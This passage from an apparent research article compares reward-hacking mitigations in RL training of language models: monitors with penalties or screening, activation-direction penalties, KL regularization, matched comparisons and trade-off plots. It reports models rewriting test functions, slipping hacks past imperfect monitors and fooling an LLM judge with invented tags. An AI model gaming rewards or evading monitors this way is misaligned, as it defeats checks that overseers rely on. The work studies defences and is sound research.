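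With a 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs, and the average hack rate was 15%. The reward values help explain this. The penalty was 3 points, so a hack received 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it did not. Since the monitor missed one hack in ten, the average reward for hacking was 0.8. False alarms lowered the average reward for honest work to 3.2 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. If the model solves a share *s* of its honest attempts at a problem, their average reward is 0.2 + 3*s*, which is more than 0.8 only if *s* is above 20%. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so hacking still had a higher average reward than honest work on any problem that the model solved less than 20% of the time. The model's average solve rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start.

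The probe did better even though it was only about 80% accurate during training. With a penalty, none of its three runs learned to hack, and none produced more than three hacked responses out of about 51,000. With screening, one run learned to hack. The probe may have detected early signs of hacking that the formal definition left out. It also had an unusual advantage, because its training examples came from models that had already learned to hack in this environment. Wong and colleagues later used a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception. Most runs with that probe hacked, and their solve rate ended slightly below the starting model's, so they retained none of the learning.

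The judge caught about 85–95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%, so it must have flagged many honest responses. The penalty still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. Both methods greatly reduced how much the model learned.

Across all monitors, hacking went above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one screening run, the monitor flagged more than half of all responses. The few hacks it missed then made up a large part of each update, and hacking spread quickly. With less accurate monitors, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening but harmed learning more. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties.

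The final solve rate rose with the monitor's average accuracy during training, with a correlation of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. Wong, Engels and Nanda attribute this to false alarms, which penalise good code or, with screening, leave less data to learn from. But hacking could also explain some of the correlation, because it reduces the solve rate, and the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training in runs that learned to hack. A correlation across whole runs cannot separate these effects. Accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the hack rate, so an experimenter who compared only hack rates could easily have missed the lower solve rates with less accurate monitors.

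### When a mitigated model beats the clean-trained baseline

The success of perfect labels surprised Wong, Engels and Nanda. If a model can learn no more than it does from clean training, no mitigation should be able to retain more than 100% of that learning.

The result is even stranger for penalties. A correctly flagged hack loses its 3 points and keeps the 0.5 for formatting, which is the same reward a wrong answer earns in the clean environment. With perfect labels, the penalty therefore gives nearly the same rewards as clean training, so the two kinds of run should produce similar results.

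One difference is that the clean environment's prompt did not mention the test function. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that the clean-trained model may have picked up a similar bad habit that the experiment did not detect, such as trying to define an evaluation function under another name. They also suggest that hacking may go along with poor reasoning more generally, so that discouraging it improves the code. With only three runs of each kind, the gap could also come from chance differences between seeds, although it passed their significance test.

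Later results are more modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which uses the same coding environment, reports that the best mitigations reached performance "comparable" to clean training. After a larger set of experiments, Wong and colleagues concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance.

The clean-trained baseline is the result of one training recipe, and a different prompt, reward or set of examples could do better. In the biography scores, for example, the clean-trained model's detail, correctness and quality summed to only 1.40, even though its reward weighted the three equally. The unmitigated model reached 1.46 while training on a different reward.

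A score above 100% therefore needs an explanation before it counts in a mitigation's favour. The measure may include something that hacking can raise, as it did for the biographies. The mitigation may also improve training even when there is no loophole, which researchers can test by applying it in the clean environment. If performance rises there too, a clean run with the same mitigation is the fairer baseline.

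### Penalising a "shortcut" score

Wu and Tang, whose results appeared in the first section, adapted the *Steering RL Training* environment to test a mitigation that needs no examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations outside coding. In each pair, one sentence expressed a wish to take an illegitimate shortcut and the other did not. For example, one person closes support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric counts closed tickets, and another fixes the problem.

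They ran 60 of the pairs through the model and averaged the differences between its internal activations on the two kinds of sentence. This average is a direction in the model's activation space, and a response's shortcut score is how far its activations point in that direction. The direction correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs and changed little during training. On coding responses, the score separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of 51–57%.

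During training, Wu and Tang compare each response's score with the average for its group, and express the difference in standard deviations as *z*. (They describe reading the activations at the last token of the prompt. All responses to a prompt share that token, so presumably the score comes from the response.) Responses with a *z* of zero or less keep their full reward *r*. For the others, there are two versions of the penalty:

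- additive: *r* − α*z*
- multiplicative: *r* × (1 − ασ(*z*))

Here α is the strength, set to 2 in the main experiments, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 towards 1.

A successful hack that earns 3.5 and has a *z* of 1 is left with 1.5 under the additive penalty, still more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer that keeps its full reward. The multiplicative penalty turns the hack's reward into about −1.6. At this strength, no response with an above-average shortcut score keeps a positive reward under the multiplicative penalty, which helps explain why that penalty suppressed hacking much better.

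The next table adds the results of training with the loophole closed. "Suppression during generation" removes the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it writes its training responses. All solve rates are for LeetCode problems where the model has no write access to the tests.

| Model and mitigation | Hack rate, trained with loophole open | Solve rate, trained with loophole open | Solve rate, trained with loophole closed |
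|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, none | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, suppression during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiplicative penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |

On Llama, suppression during generation and the additive penalty reduced hacking only to 53.4% and 47.8%.

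The multiplicative penalty recovered most of the performance lost to hacking in both models. For Phi-4-mini, the loophole lowered the solve rate by 14 points, and the penalty recovered 10.8 of them, or 77%. For Llama, it recovered 3.2 of 4.9 points, or 65%. The Llama percentage is fragile because a one-point change in the mitigated solve rate would move it by about 20 percentage points.

### What is missing without the starting model

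The share of the loss regained is not the same as learning retained, which requires the solve rate before training. Wu and Tang do not report it for either model. For Phi-4-mini with the multiplicative penalty, the answer could be very different depending on where the model started:

| Solve rate before training, if it were | Learning retained |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 77% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 38% |
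| 12% | 0% |
| 13% | −45% |

The two measures agree only if the starting model solved 1.2% of the problems, the same as the unmitigated run. If it solved 12%, the mitigation may only have preserved an ability the model already had. That would still be useful, but it would be a weaker result than readers would infer from the 77%.

Without the starting model's solve rate, we cannot tell whether the unmitigated solve rate of 1.2% means that the model never learned the task or that hacking destroyed an ability it had at the start. Unlike Qwen3-4B, both Phi-4-mini and Llama often tried to rewrite the test function from the first training step. After clean training, they still hacked in 2.5% (Phi-4-mini) and 1.9% (Llama) of responses when they had write access at test time. Without the starting models' hack rates, we cannot tell whether clean training reduced hacking, increased it or left it unchanged.

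Wu and Tang's additional results for two Qwen3 models also leave out the clean-trained baseline. On Qwen3-8B, the multiplicative penalty ended with a hacking rate of 16.0% and a solve rate of 24.5%, compared with 44.0% and 16.2% for the additive penalty. The multiplicative penalty is clearly better, but the comparison doesn't show how much either model learned or how much more it could have learned.

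### Applying a mitigation where there is no loophole

For the last column of their results table, Wu and Tang applied each mitigation in the clean environment, where there was no hacking to prevent. Few mitigation studies include this check. Any loss of performance in the clean environment is caused by the mitigation itself.

This lets us split the shortfall from clean training into two parts. With the multiplicative penalty, Phi-4-mini ended 3.2 points below the clean-trained baseline. The penalty alone lowered performance by 0.2 points in the clean environment. The other 3.0 points were lost only when the loophole was open, most likely because of the hacking that the penalty failed to stop. With suppression during generation, the total shortfall was 9.1 points, of which 2.6 came from the method itself and 6.5 from opening the loophole. For the additive penalty, the two parts were 2.5 and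 8.5 points. All three methods would therefore gain more from stopping the remaining hacks than from reducing the harm they do in the clean environment.

The multiplicative penalty lowers task performance surprisingly little. Some responses in a group will nearly always score above the average, even when none of them is a hack. At a strength of 2, the penalty on each of those responses is at least as large as its reward, even if the response is correct. The model evidently learned enough from the correct answers that scored below average.

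The differences in the clean environment amount to no more than two or three test problems, and Wu and Tang attribute them all to chance. That is plausible for the multiplicative penalty. The 2.6-point loss from suppression during generation could also be chance, but it is about a sixth of what the clean-trained model could solve, so ruling out a real drop in performance would take more test problems or more training runs. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the same method lost 3 points, or about five problems.

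The check is less informative for mitigations that respond only to hacks. A penalty driven by perfect labels would do nothing in a clean environment, so the check would always show no loss in task performance. With an imperfect monitor, the check measures how much false alarms on honest work reduce task performance. That reduction may change when the loophole is open, because the model's responses change and the monitor may make different mistakes on them.

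## Comparing mitigations at equal task performance

Wu and Tang's two weaker methods are hard to rank on Phi-4-mini because the additive penalty led to less hacking than suppression during generation but also a lower solve rate. The penalty may be better at preventing hacks, or its strength setting may have impaired learning more. An experimenter can find out with a matched comparison, which involves tuning both methods until they reach the same task performance and then comparing their hack rates.

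If one method hacks less and solves more, as the multiplicative penalty did, matching is unnecessary. Sometimes two runs also reach about the same performance without tuning, as in the Countdown-Code experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Responses that the monitor flags update only one of these sets, and the experimenters delete that set after training. In a control version, every response updated both sets. After the deletion, the control solved about as many puzzles as GRAFT, so weaker learning cannot explain why GRAFT hacked on almost no responses while the control hacked on roughly 22%.

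In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), closing off exploits in the environments of tool-using agents also left task success nearly unchanged. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### What to hold equal

Training every model for the same number of steps is simplest, but it favors any method that slows learning. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, hacking became dominant after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. A change that halved the speed of all learning would delay the hacking to around step 160 to 200, so the run might end with a low hack rate.

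Comparing mitigations at equal compute is useful to a developer with a fixed compute budget, provided that the experimenter counts everything a mitigation needs, including calls to a judge model. Sometimes a mitigation needs little extra compute. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on the reward. In the paper's mathematics experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses for that update took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%. As with equal steps, one model may still learn less than another from the same compute.

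Matching on proxy reward can't reveal whether a mitigation reduces both hacks and correct answers. Both count towards proxy reward, so when two models have the same total, the one with fewer hacks must have more correct answers. A successful mitigation also tends to lower the proxy reward, as the Qwen Team's did, so the experimenter would have to compare the mitigated model with an early checkpoint of the unmitigated run.

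A fourth option is to match how far training has moved each model from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model π and a starting model π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(*y*) − log π₀(*y*)] over responses *y* sampled from π

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives response *y*. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model produces responses that the starting model would rarely give. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

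KL divergence does not show what kind of change took place. If a model goes from hacking 1% of the time to 90%, the divergence is at least 3.8 nats, or at least 1.8 nats if it started at 10%. Going from solving 20% of problems to 60% can take as little as 0.4 nats. Two models with the same divergence may therefore have learned very different things. Moya and colleagues make the same point about KL penalties, which limit the size of a change but not its direction.

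The distance also depends on which text it is measured on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes divergence only on prompt tokens and leaves the model's responses free to change. On three tasks, this kept hack rates under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. A model trained this way could stay close to its starting point on prompts while moving far from it on responses.

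Matching on task performance most directly addresses the worry that a mitigation lowers hacking by stopping the model from learning. Two models that each solve 18% of the problems may still solve different ones or perform differently on other tasks, and one may have needed much more compute to reach that rate. The most serious difficulty is statistical, because the mitigation itself affects task performance.

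### The matching procedure

A matched comparison takes six steps:

1. Fix the performance measure before training. Every model should face the same problems with the loophole closed and the same sampling settings.
2. Choose several strengths for each mitigation in advance. For a penalty, this is the number of points it subtracts. Prompts have no natural scale, but an experimenter can write a series that runs from mild to strict.
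3. Train several seeds at each strength, and average their performance and hack rates. Include the runs that went badly.
4. Pick a performance level that both mitigations reached. For each one, draw a straight line between the two nearest settings and read off the hack rate at that level.
5. Report the difference between the two hack rates with an interval.
6. Do not extend either line beyond the settings that were tested.

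Several studies already do part of this. Wu and Tang varied the strength of both versions of their penalty and plotted the hack rate and solve rate at each value. The GRAFT paper also tested several penalty sizes as a baseline, but reports only the one with the highest proxy reward and the lowest rate of detectable hacks. A developer might well choose a penalty that way, since both are visible during training. However, the model trained with that penalty still hacked on about 26% of responses in a way the monitor could not detect. Results for a single penalty size also aren't enough for a matched comparison.

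Here is an invented example with three strengths for each of two mitigations:

| Strength | Penalty: solved | Penalty: hacked | Prompting: solved | Prompting: hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24% | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Medium | 20% | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| Strong | 16% | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Strong prompting has the lowest hack rate in the table, at 3%, but also the lowest solve rate. Someone who looked only at hack rates would choose it.

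We can compare the two mitigations at a solve rate of 18% by linear interpolation. For the penalty, 18% is halfway between the solve rates of the strong and medium settings, so the hack rate is halfway between 4% and 12%, which is 8%. For prompting, 18% is one fifth of the way from the medium setting's solve rate to the weak setting's, so the hack rate is 10 + (1/5) × 15 = 13%. At this solve rate, the penalty's hack rate is 5 percentage points lower than prompting's.

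Both mitigations cover solve rates from 16% to 22%, and the penalty has the lower hack rate throughout, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The straight lines simplify the data, which curve upwards for both mitigations. Fitting a parabola to each set instead gives hack rates of 6.8% for the penalty and 12.4% for the other mitigation at a solve rate of 18%, so the conclusion is the same.

No penalty run has a solve rate as low as strong prompting's 12%. Extending the penalty's line downwards would give a hack rate of zero at a 14% solve rate and an impossible −4% at 12%. Comparing the two at 12% therefore requires training more models with a stronger penalty.

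The interval in step 5 has to allow for errors in both the hack rates and the solve rates. Suppose each average hack rate in the table has a standard error of 2 points. If we treat the solve rates as exact, the 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. But a one-point error in the solve rates would shift the matched hack rate by 2 points for the penalty and 3 points for prompting, the slopes of their lines. If each average solve rate has a standard error of 1 point, the interval widens to between −2 and 12 points, and the penalty's advantage is no longer clear. This assumes the two kinds of error are independent. If the seeds that hack more also solve less, the interval is wider still. Resampling whole runs, with each run's solve rate and hack rate kept together, accounts for this correlation but works poorly with only a few seeds.

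The example also assumes that settings with more hacking solve more problems. They can instead solve fewer, as happened with the multiplicative penalty on Phi-4-mini. The relationship can also reverse within one mitigation. A very weak penalty lets the model hack instead of solving problems, and a very strong one may prevent learning, so the same solve rate could appear at both ends of the range. In that case, the experimenter should interpolate only between neighboring strengths and report both matches. A developer who had to choose between them would take the one with less hacking.

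### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an influential early comparison of this kind, held KL divergence equal. It studied what happens when training optimizes too strongly for the score of a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels. The gold model's score served as the true reward.

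They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the distance from the starting model grew. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score *R*:

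- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The starting model's score is set to zero. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes the gains run out sooner. The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model's size and how much data it was trained on.

We can find each peak by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that *d*, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

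Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it probably fails at very short distances.

They also tested the standard protection against overoptimization, a penalty subtracted from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. The runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence whatever the size of the penalty, so there was no sign that the penalty steered training towards better responses. The gold score stopped changing earlier when there was a penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could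 be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Saved checkpoints from an unmitigated run provide a baseline for testing reward hacking mitigations, and this baseline requires no extra training. Plotting the checkpoints' hack rates against their solve rates gives a curve that shows how the two change together during training. A model trained with a mitigation that only slows learning should land on or near that curve. We can conclude that a mitigation does more only if the model trained with it hacks less than unmitigated checkpoints with the same solve rate.

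Early stopping can reduce hacking as well as other strong mitigations do, but it may also lower task performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments where the true reward was known. The rule always stopped training before the true reward began to fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

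Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, so at equal divergence reinforcement learning looks slower both to improve and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Mitigations can also differ in how much divergence they need to reach the same performance, so KL divergence is more useful for tracking progress within one method than for comparing two.

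### Later work on KL divergence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error in predicting how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses was half that of a quadratic curve. In the same paper, a correction that discourages long answers changed the win rates models reached at a given distance, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

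Writers disagree about what the 2022 result implies for KL penalties. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that an explicit penalty adds little to stopping at a chosen KL threshold, but points out that the threshold also limits KL divergence, so the result is no reason to ignore KL divergence. Lambert's textbook states that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL divergence, although training may take more steps to get there. This contradicts what Gao and colleagues found, but they tested the penalty in one setup and expected the result to depend on the settings, so the two statements could both be true of different training runs.

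There is better evidence that other methods can improve on a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the model to responses for which the reward model has enough data to be reliable. This method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could. A fixed limit on distance from the starting model is crude because the reward model may be accurate far away in one direction and wrong nearby in another.

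Ackermann and colleagues found a similar advantage for "reference resets", which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the starting model with the current one as the reference point. On a Reddit summarization task scored by a gold reward model, resets produced higher scores than an ordinary penalty at any strength they tried. In theory, the best possible model after *i* resets is the same as with an ordinary penalty *i* times weaker. But weakening the ordinary penalty did not produce the same gains, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

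Their mathematics experiments show when a KL penalty helps. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one condition, a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model judged them, and the trained models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems:

| Training | 0.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, program | 1.5B model, judge |
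|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points with the program, averaged over three seeds, but kept the larger model from failing almost completely with the judge. The same penalty can therefore look harmful or essential depending on how easy the reward is to hack, and testing it in only one condition would show only one of these effects.

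A plot against KL divergence also has to show the true reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares its method with standard training at equal KL divergence, on the grounds that a high reward might otherwise come from moving unreasonably far from the starting model. Its method earned more reward at almost every KL divergence, but this was the reward the models were trained on. The KL penalty in the 2022 study also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but it did not measurably raise the gold score. A method can therefore look better on this kind of plot when it has only improved the proxy score.

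### The bias from selecting runs by performance

Groups of runs matched on task performance may differ in other ways, because the mitigation itself affects performance. Statisticians call this kind of matching conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, analyzed adjustment for variables that the treatment has changed. As Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) summarize the result, a naive adjustment has no valid causal interpretation unless the variable is essentially random given the treatment and background characteristics.

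The bias can reverse a result. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed more than 1,000 people a short biography of a Colorado judge. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But when the analysis included only people who saw the judge's politics as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points.

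This happened because the endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to the judge. People who felt close to the judge after seeing the endorsement were noticeably more conservative than those who felt close without seeing it. Comparing these two sets of people lost the benefit of random assignment, even though no one's own politics had changed.

Discarding weak training runs can do the same thing, because hacked runs are often weak. In the GRAFT experiments, two of the three unmitigated runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below the starting model's. Dropping the collapsed runs would leave only one unmitigated run. Ackermann and colleagues' larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training but only 1.9% after it learned to fool the judge. A rule that excluded failed runs would drop this one, even though it shows the hacking that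 the experiment was meant to detect.

Suppose we train a model with ten seeds under each of two mitigations. With mitigation A, five runs solve 20% of the problems and hack 2% of the time, and the other five solve 6% and hack 80% of the time. With mitigation B, all ten runs solve 17% and hack 10% of the time.

| | A: solved | A: hacked | B: solved | B: hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 13% | 41% | 17% | 10% |
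| Only runs that solve at least 15% | 20% | 2% | 17% | 10% |

B is clearly better when all runs are included. Excluding the weak runs makes A appear better on both measures, even though half of its runs learned to hack. Matching the two groups by keeping only runs with solve rates between 15% and 21% would create the same false impression.

Selecting checkpoints can hide hacking too. If an experimenter keeps the checkpoint with the highest solve rate from each run, the checkpoint for a run that started hacking at step 100 may come from step 90. That is fair if the developer would also stop training there, but then the stopping rule is part of the mitigation, and the experimenter needs to fix it in advance and apply it to every run. The rule also cannot rely on a measure of true performance that the developer would not have during real training.

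Checking that the groups have similar average performance does not remove the bias. Montgomery and colleagues note that a nonsignificant difference does not prove that the treatment had no effect on the variable. Even if the averages are equal, the treatment may have raised performance for some runs and lowered it for others. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from leading political science journals and found that 46.7% conditioned on variables that the treatment could have affected.

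To avoid this problem, Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002 to group participants by how each would respond under both treatments, instead of by how they responded to the one they received. As Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Principal Stratification* explains, the treatment cannot change which group someone belongs to, so comparing the treatments within a group measures a causal effect. For training runs, one such group would be the seeds that reach a solve rate of 18% under both mitigations.

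In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which discusses trials of internet-based therapies, notes that researchers therefore need untestable assumptions to decide who belongs in which group. In machine learning, an experimenter can use the same seed with each mitigation, which can give both runs the same initial conditions and the same order of problems. But the two models start to produce different responses after the first few updates, so the seed may be a poor predictor of how either run will end. The seeds that succeed under both mitigations may also be few and unrepresentative. If runs with mitigation A usually collapse, a comparison among the few that don't is of little use to a developer.

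### Matching settings instead of runs

The matching procedure avoids most of this bias because it matches strength settings and averages over every run at each setting, including the seeds that collapsed. The experimenter chooses the settings before seeing any results, so they are part of the treatment. In the ten-seed example, A would be compared using its average solve rate of 13% and hack rate of 41%.

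The result is the amount of hacking a developer should expect from each mitigation if they tuned each one to give an average solve rate of 18%. In the earlier example, that is 8% for the penalty and 13% for prompting. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from any particular mechanism inside the model. Splitting an effect into the part that passes through learning and the part that doesn't would need much stronger assumptions, including that nothing unmeasured affects both learning and hacking.

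The comparison can still be biased, because nobody has trained a model at the interpolated setting and chance differences between seeds can influence which settings appear to match. The experimenter can check for both problems by choosing the mitigation strengths that should give a solve rate of 18%, training new seeds at those strengths and reporting the results separately. If the new runs average 15% instead, the original match was poor.

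The unmatched results belong in the paper too. When some people in an experiment don't follow their assigned treatment, the simplest fix, as Montgomery and colleagues describe, is to compare everyone by assigned group. The equivalent for a mitigation is to report the average solve rate and hack rate at every planned strength, along with the number of failed runs. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the chosen performance level.

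Results for individual runs matter as well, because the average may not match any of them. An average hack rate of 13% could mean that every run hacks about 13% of the time, or that one run in eight hacks constantly and the others never do. If only one run hacks, a developer who trains several models and tests them carefully might be able to discard the bad one, but this wouldn't help if every model had the problem.

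## Plotting the trade-off between hacking and task performance

A matched comparison shows which mitigation leads to less hacking at one level of task performance. A developer who hasn't settled on a level needs to see the whole range. The usual plot puts task performance on the horizontal axis and hack rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each trained model. The best models, which solve many problems and rarely hack, are at the lower right.

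### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it solves at least as many problems, hacks no more often, and is better on at least one of these measures. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Along the frontier, a developer can reduce hacking only by choosing a model that solves fewer problems.

In Wu and Tang's results on Phi-4-mini, the frontier is a single point, as it is for Llama-3.2-3B. Besides the methods described earlier, they tested a judge penalty, which penalizes responses that Claude Haiku 4.5 considers an attempt to exploit the evaluator. With this penalty, Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 31.6% and a solve rate of 8.1%, so the judge penalty dominates both suppression during generation (72.3% and 6.1%) and the additive penalty (64.8% and 4.2%). The multiplicative penalty, at 24.9% and 12.0%, dominates all three. On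 these measurements, a developer would choose the multiplicative penalty regardless of how much they cared about hacking.

### Strength sweeps

That comparison used only one strength for each method, but a method's position can depend heavily on its strength. Wu and Tang also varied the coefficient α of both penalties on Phi-4-mini. With the multiplicative penalty, hacking fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and then leveled off. If they had tested only α = 1, this penalty would have had the highest hack rate of all their mitigations.

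The reward arithmetic may explain why the change is so abrupt. At α = 2, as in the earlier example, a successful hack with a shortcut score one standard deviation above its group's average gets a negative reward. At α = 1, the same hack gets about 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. Hacks with shortcut scores below their group's average keep their full reward at any α, which may be why raising α further made little difference.

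With the additive penalty, the solve rate peaked at α = 2 and was lower at α = 5. Wu and Tang attribute this to a larger fixed deduction taking more reward away from honest responses.

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties from 0.25 to 0.75. A penalty of 0 would train the model on the proxy reward, and a penalty of 1 would train it on the true reward, because a hack would then earn the same as a failure. Larger penalties during Countdown-Code training also reduced hacking on LeetCode problems, from 14% to 3% of the responses that passed the visible tests. Those results include only hack rates, so they can't go on a trade-off plot.

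To build a frontier from a sweep, we plot each setting's solve rate and hack rate, averaged over all its seeds, and remove any setting that another dominates. In the invented example from the previous section, the penalty settings had solve rates of 24%, 20% and 16% with hack rates of 30%, 12% and 4%, and the prompting settings had solve rates of 22%, 17% and 12% with hack rates of 25%, 10% and 3%. No setting dominates another, so all six are on the frontier. Yet the hack rate was lower with the penalty at every matched solve rate from 16% to 22%, so dominance between individual settings is too strict a test to separate the two methods.

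### Hypervolume

Hypervolume compares whole sets of settings. With two measures, it is the area that a method's points dominate, bounded by a reference point that represents a poor result.

With a reference point of 10% solved and 40% hacked, the strong penalty covers solve rates from 10% to 16% and hack rates from 4% to 40%, a rectangle of 6 × 36 = 216 squared percentage points. The medium penalty extends the area to a solve rate of 20% for hack rates above 12%, which adds 4 × 28 = 112. The weak penalty adds 4 × 10 = 40, for a total of 368. The same calculation for prompting gives 74 + 150 + 75 = 299.

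*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains why hypervolume is so widely used. If every point in one set is matched or beaten by a point in a second set, and the reverse isn't true, the second set always has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is worse than all the points. Changing the units of either axis doesn't affect how the sets rank, but using a logarithmic axis can, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

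The choice of reference point matters much more:

| Reference point (solved, hacked) | Penalty | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40% | 368 | 299 |
| 0%, 100% | 2,168 | 1,989 |
| 20%, 31% | 4 | 12 |

Moving the reference point to the worst possible corner shrinks the penalty's lead from 23% to 9%, because most of the added area belongs to both methods. With a reference point of 20% and 31%, prompting scores higher, because only the weak setting of each method still counts. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives an example in which even a small shift in the reference point reverses the ranking, changing scores of 44 and 40 to 48 and 49.

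*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule, which sets the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value of each measure on the frontier. In our example, this gives a reference point of 10.8% and 32.7%, and scores of 243 for the penalty and 188 for prompting. The rule leaves the experimenter less room to pick a favorable reference point, but adding a new method to the plot can change every method's score. A paper that reports hypervolume should therefore state the reference point and the solve and hack rates behind it.

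Li and Yao's own measure, which doesn't require a reference point, is the smallest total distance that one method's points would have to move to match or beat all of the other's. In our example, the penalty's points would have to move by a total of 4 percentage points and prompting's by 9. The total adds changes in solve rate to changes in hack rate, so it assumes that a percentage point of each is equally important.

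### Mixing two models

Suppose a developer deploys two models and sends each query to one of them at random. If a share *w* of queries goes to the first model, the averages are

- solve rate = *w* × *s*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *s*₂
- hack rate = *w* × *h*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *h*₂

By changing *w*, the developer can get any pair of averages on the straight line between the two points. Judged by these averages, a third method is useful only if it lies on the better side of that line, which is below it when the hack rate is on the vertical axis.

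This is a stricter test than checking whether one individual setting dominates another. Medium prompting has a solve rate of 17% and a hack rate of 10%. Sending a quarter of queries to the medium penalty model and the rest to the strong one gives the same solve rate with a hack rate of 6%. Weak prompting has a solve rate of 22% and a hack rate of 25%. Splitting queries equally between the weak and medium penalty models matches that solve rate and lowers the hack rate to 21%.

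Strong prompting has the lowest hack rate of the six settings, but it fails a similar test. A system that declines every query has solve and hack rates of zero. If a developer uses the strong penalty model but declines one query in four at random, the result is 12% solved and 3% hacked, so random refusal matches strong prompting on both averages.

A trade-off plot should also include the starting model, since using it requires no additional training. If it solves 12% of the problems and almost never hacks, it dominates strong prompting.

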